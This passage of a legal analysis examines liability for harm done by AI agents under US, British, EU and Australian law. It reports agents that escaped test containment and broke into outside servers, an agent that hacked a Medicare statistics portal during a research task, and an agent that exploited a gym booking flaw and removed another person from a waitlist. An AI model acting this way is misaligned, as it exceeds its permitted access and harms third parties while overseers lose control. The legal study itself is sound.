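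In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers sued over "light" cigarettes under Maine's general law on deceptive practices. The federal cigarette law displaced only state requirements "based on smoking and health". The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because a duty not to deceive people applies to every business and isn't based on smoking.

A federal bill that displaced every state law "relating to" AI could end California's case, but the case would probably survive a bill that displaced only state laws that single out AI.

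The Justice Department can also sue a state, but it has to show that the state is violating the Constitution or a federal statute. No federal statute covers liability for AI, so state law has little to conflict with. The department might argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the pork came from other states. California's case against OpenAI would be easier to defend, because the company is in San Francisco.

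Withholding federal money is the least direct method. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and a president can't impose them without authority from Congress. They also put pressure on the governor, who may badly want the money but in most states can't dismiss the attorney general.

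### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. That April, it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department does not appear to have challenged any state's case over the AI break-ins.

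The order can't override a state law by itself. It targets "State AI laws", which could include AB 316 but would not naturally include public nuisance law or a general consumer-protection statute. A successful challenge to AB 316 would still help OpenAI in California, because the company could again argue that its agents had acted autonomously.

### The bills that would override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Even that ban exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so it would probably not have blocked a case like California's.

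A year later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

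GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as preempting state laws "related to AI development". If the final statute used that phrase without exempting general laws, OpenAI would have a good argument under *Morales* that it preempts a nuisance claim about unsafe tests, because testing a model is part of developing it. California's claim about misleading safety statements would be more likely to survive, because the duty not to mislead customers is not specific to AI.

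In September, Senate negotiators had a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A federal duty of care could help victims of misuse, who must now persuade a court that the developer owed them any duty. It would help them much less if only a federal agency could enforce it. The states would then have given up their own AI laws for protection that depends on presidential appointees.

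| Federal measure | Status | State laws written for AI | General state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | Task force set up in January 2026 | The Justice Department can challenge them in court | Probably unaffected |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released in June 2026 | Suspended for three years if they concern AI development | Depends on the final wording |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Overridden | Probably unaffected, unless the final wording is broad |

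None of these bills had become law by early December. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to last beyond the midterm elections. Trahan has backed both a draft that would suspend state laws and the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier to sue developers. One possible compromise would combine the two, giving companies a single set of national rules and victims a clearer right to compensation.

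### Bills that would create or limit liability

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but only some of them concern who pays for harm.

The bills that would expand liability differ in what a victim has to prove. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so a hacked company would no longer have to persuade a judge that a model is a product. It would also let states keep stronger protections. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would require a victim to prove that the developer was reckless, so it would help a victim of OpenAI's agents more than a victim of the Irregular tests, where the staff apparently didn't know the machines were online.

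In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would limit AI developers' liability. A developer that published enough technical information about its model would be immune from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used it. The immunity would not cover recklessness. It also would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents weren't working for a professional with clients.

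### Whether the companies want an exemption

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption, but ABC News did not report which companies he meant or what exactly they wanted. He may have been thinking partly of the antitrust exemption AI companies had sought.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over an Illinois bill that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes, such as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic opposed it.

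Bessent's claim is partly right about OpenAI, which has backed a limited exemption. But the Illinois bill would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which caused far less damage than the bill requires, and no leading developer appears to have publicly asked for immunity from all lawsuits. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web. Supporting regulation while opposing liability can make commercial sense, because audit costs are easier to predict than jury awards.

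### Strict liability or negligence

Most of these bills leave open a more basic choice, between making developers pay only for carelessness and making them strictly liable.

Suppose a developer tests a hacking agent. The developer checks that the test machines are offline, keeps an engineer on duty and has a system that stops any run in which the agent escapes. The agent finds an unknown flaw, gets out and enters a payroll company's servers before the engineer can react. The payroll company spends $600,000 on investigation and repairs. Assume the law allows it to recover purely financial losses.

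Under negligence the payroll company probably gets nothing, because the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability it gets the $600,000.

The best argument for strict liability is that it makes the developer consider whether to run the test at all. Suppose that even with good precautions, one test in 200 leads to a break-in like this one, and each test therefore costs outsiders $3,000 on average. If repeating a test is worth only $2,000 to the developer, the developer will still run it under a negligence rule, because the developer has been careful and somebody else bears the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would skip the test or find a safer way to run it.

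Strict liability also avoids a long dispute about what the developer's staff knew and did, which greatly helps a victim when the developer holds the records.

The best argument for negligence is that the tests also benefit people other than the developer. Suppose the repeated test also gives the public $5,000 worth of warning about what the model can do, and the developer can't charge anyone for it. The test is now worth $7,000 in total and costs $3,000 in expected harm, so the developer should run it. But under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm and receive only $2,000 of the benefit, so it would cancel the test and might release a more dangerous model.

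A supporter of strict liability could answer that the same rule should apply after release, because a developer that had to pay for any harm its model did when customers used it would have a strong reason to test it first. But this would also make the developer responsible for criminals' decisions, and could discourage it from selling models to defenders.

American courts probably won't adopt strict liability for AI on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks they are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and they consider factors including the activity's value to the community.

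Negligence can be easier to prove than it sounds. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. A court could also infer carelessness when a developer's agent is found inside a stranger's server. The developer in this example could use its records to rebut that inference, but one that had never checked the internet connection could not.

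The case for strict liability is stronger for break-ins during tests than for misuse. During a test, the developer chooses the task, the machines and the timing, while the victim doesn't know there is anything to guard against. The developer is also better able than the victim to insure against the loss. Paul Ohm's proposal to Congress would not help the payroll company, because nobody was physically hurt.

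## The law in Britain, the European Union and Australia

OpenAI's agents also got into computers outside the United States. British and Australian hacking laws share the CFAA's main limitation. They punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, not companies that carelessly release an agent that does so. New European rules will make developers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness, but only individuals can claim compensation. Australia is considering the biggest change, which would make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own AI model.

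### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British judges have previously refused to extend an old law to cover a new kind of hacking. In the 1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into British Telecom's Prestel information service, including a mailbox belonging to Prince Philip. Britain had no hacking offence, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The House of Lords, then the highest court, cleared them in 1988, and Parliament responded by passing the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

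Section 1 of the Act makes it a crime to make a computer do anything with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The hacker doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind. But OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack only the company's own test machines.

*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that section 1 probably would not cover such a case. It identifies a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do real harm.

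Section 3, which carries up to ten years in prison, does not fill this gap. It covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act itself is unauthorised. Suppose an engineer learns that an agent is inside a hospital's network and tells it to run one more program, not caring whether the network crashes. The engineer is guilty under section 3, but a colleague who never checked whether the test machine was online is not, however careless that was.

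The Computer Misuse Act is stricter than American law about supplying tools. Under section 3A, a person commits an offence by supplying a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if they don't want the crime to succeed. Every large developer knows that some customers will misuse its model, so under a very literal reading they would all be committing an offence. Official guidance avoids this result by having prosecutors consider whether a tool is widely sold and has legitimate uses. A developer that sold an unfiltered model to a customer it suspected of extortion would face much greater legal risk.

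Attributing an employee's state of mind to a company is also harder in Britain than in the United States. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". Parliament loosened this rule in 2023 for economic crimes committed by senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was designed to extend the change to all offences. Even with that extension, what OpenAI's on-call staff knew would matter less than what its senior managers knew.

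In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. This is the main reform under discussion, but it would not close the gap for victims of escaped agents. Mishcon de Reya worry that organisations which go beyond their own systems to defend themselves may break the same law as their attackers. Protecting these organisations would be sensible, but it would not help those victims either.

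The Act gives victims no right to sue, so they would have to rely mostly on negligence. English negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from other batches while the power was off. A hacked company would therefore do best to show that the agents had damaged its property.

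### The EU's new product liability rules

EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but need not prove that the developer was careless.

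The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its connection to the harm. If a developer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. In a technically complex case, the court can presume a defect or a connection to the harm that the claimant has shown to be likely. A developer also can't reduce what it owes by arguing that a criminal contributed to the harm.

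Suppose a man in Lyon asks an agent to fix his internet connection, and the agent gets into a neighbour's computer and deletes her family photographs. The neighbour pays €900 to have them recovered. She can claim the €900 from the agent's developer, even though she never bought the agent. If the developer is American, she may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU instead. She can't claim for the loss of her dressmaking business's accounts, which were on the same computer, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

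Hugging Face would gain almost nothing from these rules:

- Only natural persons can claim, apart from those who take over a person's claim, such as an insurer.
- Code and datasets that a company keeps for its business are professional data.
- The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not copying, and it does not cover purely financial loss.
- Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

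The July attack also happened too early. A business that fell victim to a later test break-in would still face the other obstacles.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have been more useful to companies bringing claims because it would have covered any kind of victim and any harm that national law compensates. The claimant would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

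Hacked companies in Europe must therefore rely on national law, which varies considerably. Germany's main negligence provision protects listed rights such as health and property, so a German company would face something like the American economic loss rule. The French Civil Code, by contrast, makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness, with no general exception for financial loss.

Hugging Face has an office in Paris and might want to sue in France for this reason, but a French judge might have to apply Virginia's law if the servers were there. Under EU rules, a court usually applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurred.

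### Reporting incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. According to Axios, the more consequential rules for high-risk AI systems are still to come.

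It is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. That exemption may cover the research model but probably doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI could also argue that the attack wasn't serious enough, because the Act's definition of a serious incident concerns harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. Any report would go to regulators rather than the victim, and the Act gives the victim no right to compensation.

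EU criminal law has a gap similar to Britain's. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional hacking and to hold a company liable if poor supervision let someone under its authority commit the crime for its benefit. A prosecutor could use this rule if a careless manager let an employee hack a competitor, but if an AI agent did the hacking, nobody may have committed the underlying crime.

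### The Australian gym booking

The same problem can arise for an ordinary user, as it did in an Australian incident from August 2026. Andrew Bird, who works for an AI company in Melbourne, wanted a place in an often overbooked pilates class. He gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on Anthropic's Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months before bookings were supposed to open.

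Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It removed the person in first place, which made him third, and then told him it couldn't put the person back. These details come from ABC News in Australia, as summarised on a Chinese news site (凤凰网, *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统*, 2026). Bird said the agent had gone further than he imagined (Tidy, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, 2026).

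Australia's federal Criminal Code prohibits accessing or changing restricted data without authorisation, but only if the defendant intends the access or change and knows it is unauthorised. Bird's request for a booking was innocent. His question about the waiting list would be riskier if he already knew that the agent had exploited a flaw, but asking whether something is possible isn't ordering it. Prosecuting him would also look petty, because he tried to undo the change and had the agent report the flaw to the software company.

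Several parties could share the blame in a civil case, including Bird, Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers and the company whose booking software had the flaw. The loss was too small for anyone to sue over. If the agent had instead taken a patient off a surgery waiting list and her condition had worsened, she would have had a real claim. Australia's consumer law has long counted software as goods and lets people claim for injuries caused by defective goods. That law would have been little help to the gym because, apart from injuries, its product liability rules mostly cover household property.

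### OpenAI's agent and Medicare

A much more important Australian case began at about 4 a.m. on June 19, 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, the agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

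The break-in happened during a research task, not a hacking exercise, which weakens any argument that a developer only needs to worry about containment when it tests a model's hacking ability. Like the attack on RubyGems, it came before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. But the tabled documents suggest that OpenAI's security team recorded it only in August, after reviewing old runs, so the people who approved the restart probably didn't know about it.

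OpenAI then waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency didn't look at it until the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited in order to establish more facts, which he now considers a mistake. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A five-day rule like the one in the European code would have required OpenAI to report the breach by about August 17.

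Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially promised "legal consequences", and a government taskforce considered whether to involve law enforcement. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thought it would be very difficult to prove that OpenAI had the required intent or knowledge.

Australian prosecutors have one advantage over American ones. Under the Criminal Code, they can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. Evidence that managers routinely ignored escapes might help them prove this, but it would be harder to prove if the managers had not known about the escapes.

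In November the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has not published the findings of its review, so outsiders can't tell whether the reason was difficulty proving intent, the minor harm or something else.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

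Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. One is that officials consider a new offence for a company responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended or knew about a break-in.

Existing offences of this kind require a person to have committed a crime first. In Britain, for example, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery only if a person connected with it paid a bribe. Copying that rule for hacking would achieve little, because an AI agent can't commit the first crime. The Australian wording avoids this problem by referring to the AI model's harmful conduct instead of an offence.

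Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps comes close to punishing negligence, and there is still little agreement on which precautions are reasonable. A fair law would specify at least the basic precautions, such as checking internet connections and stopping a test after a model escapes.

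The offence, like the threat of lawsuits, could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. The review recommends considering compulsory reporting within a time limit, and protections for developers that come forward.

The recommendations are not yet law and do not themselves create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 with a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

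### Reaching a company in California

A foreign prosecutor can usually claim jurisdiction over an American developer. The British and Australian hacking laws, for example, cover attacks from abroad on computers in their own countries. Getting a defendant into court is harder. A country can't extradite a company, and the United States generally extradites an individual only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. It might refuse to send Australia an executive accused of failing to prevent a break-in, because American law has no equivalent offence.

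Most of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew is also in the United States. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their investigators demand data directly from American technology companies, but the investigators can't use these agreements to target an American company's own messages. For those, they would have to ask the Justice Department for help under older treaties, which often takes many months. That gives the department some influence over a foreign case against a company it has chosen not to charge.

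A civil claimant has a better option under a US federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets a judge order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a foreign case. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the chipmaker AMD could ask for Intel's documents to support a complaint to the European Commission. But judges are not required to help, and the trial judge later refused AMD's request.

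A claimant who wins must still collect the money. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments for compensation if the foreign court had a proper basis for hearing the case, but the state's recognition statute excludes fines and penalties. An Australian regulator that fined OpenAI would have to collect from the company's assets in Australia or threaten its access to Australian customers. That threat may be more effective than a court order, because the big developers want to sell their models in Australia.

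For many foreign victims, suing in San Francisco would be most practical. A German company could bring a claim there under California's CDAFA, demand OpenAI's internal messages in discovery and enforce the judgment without a second case. It would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.
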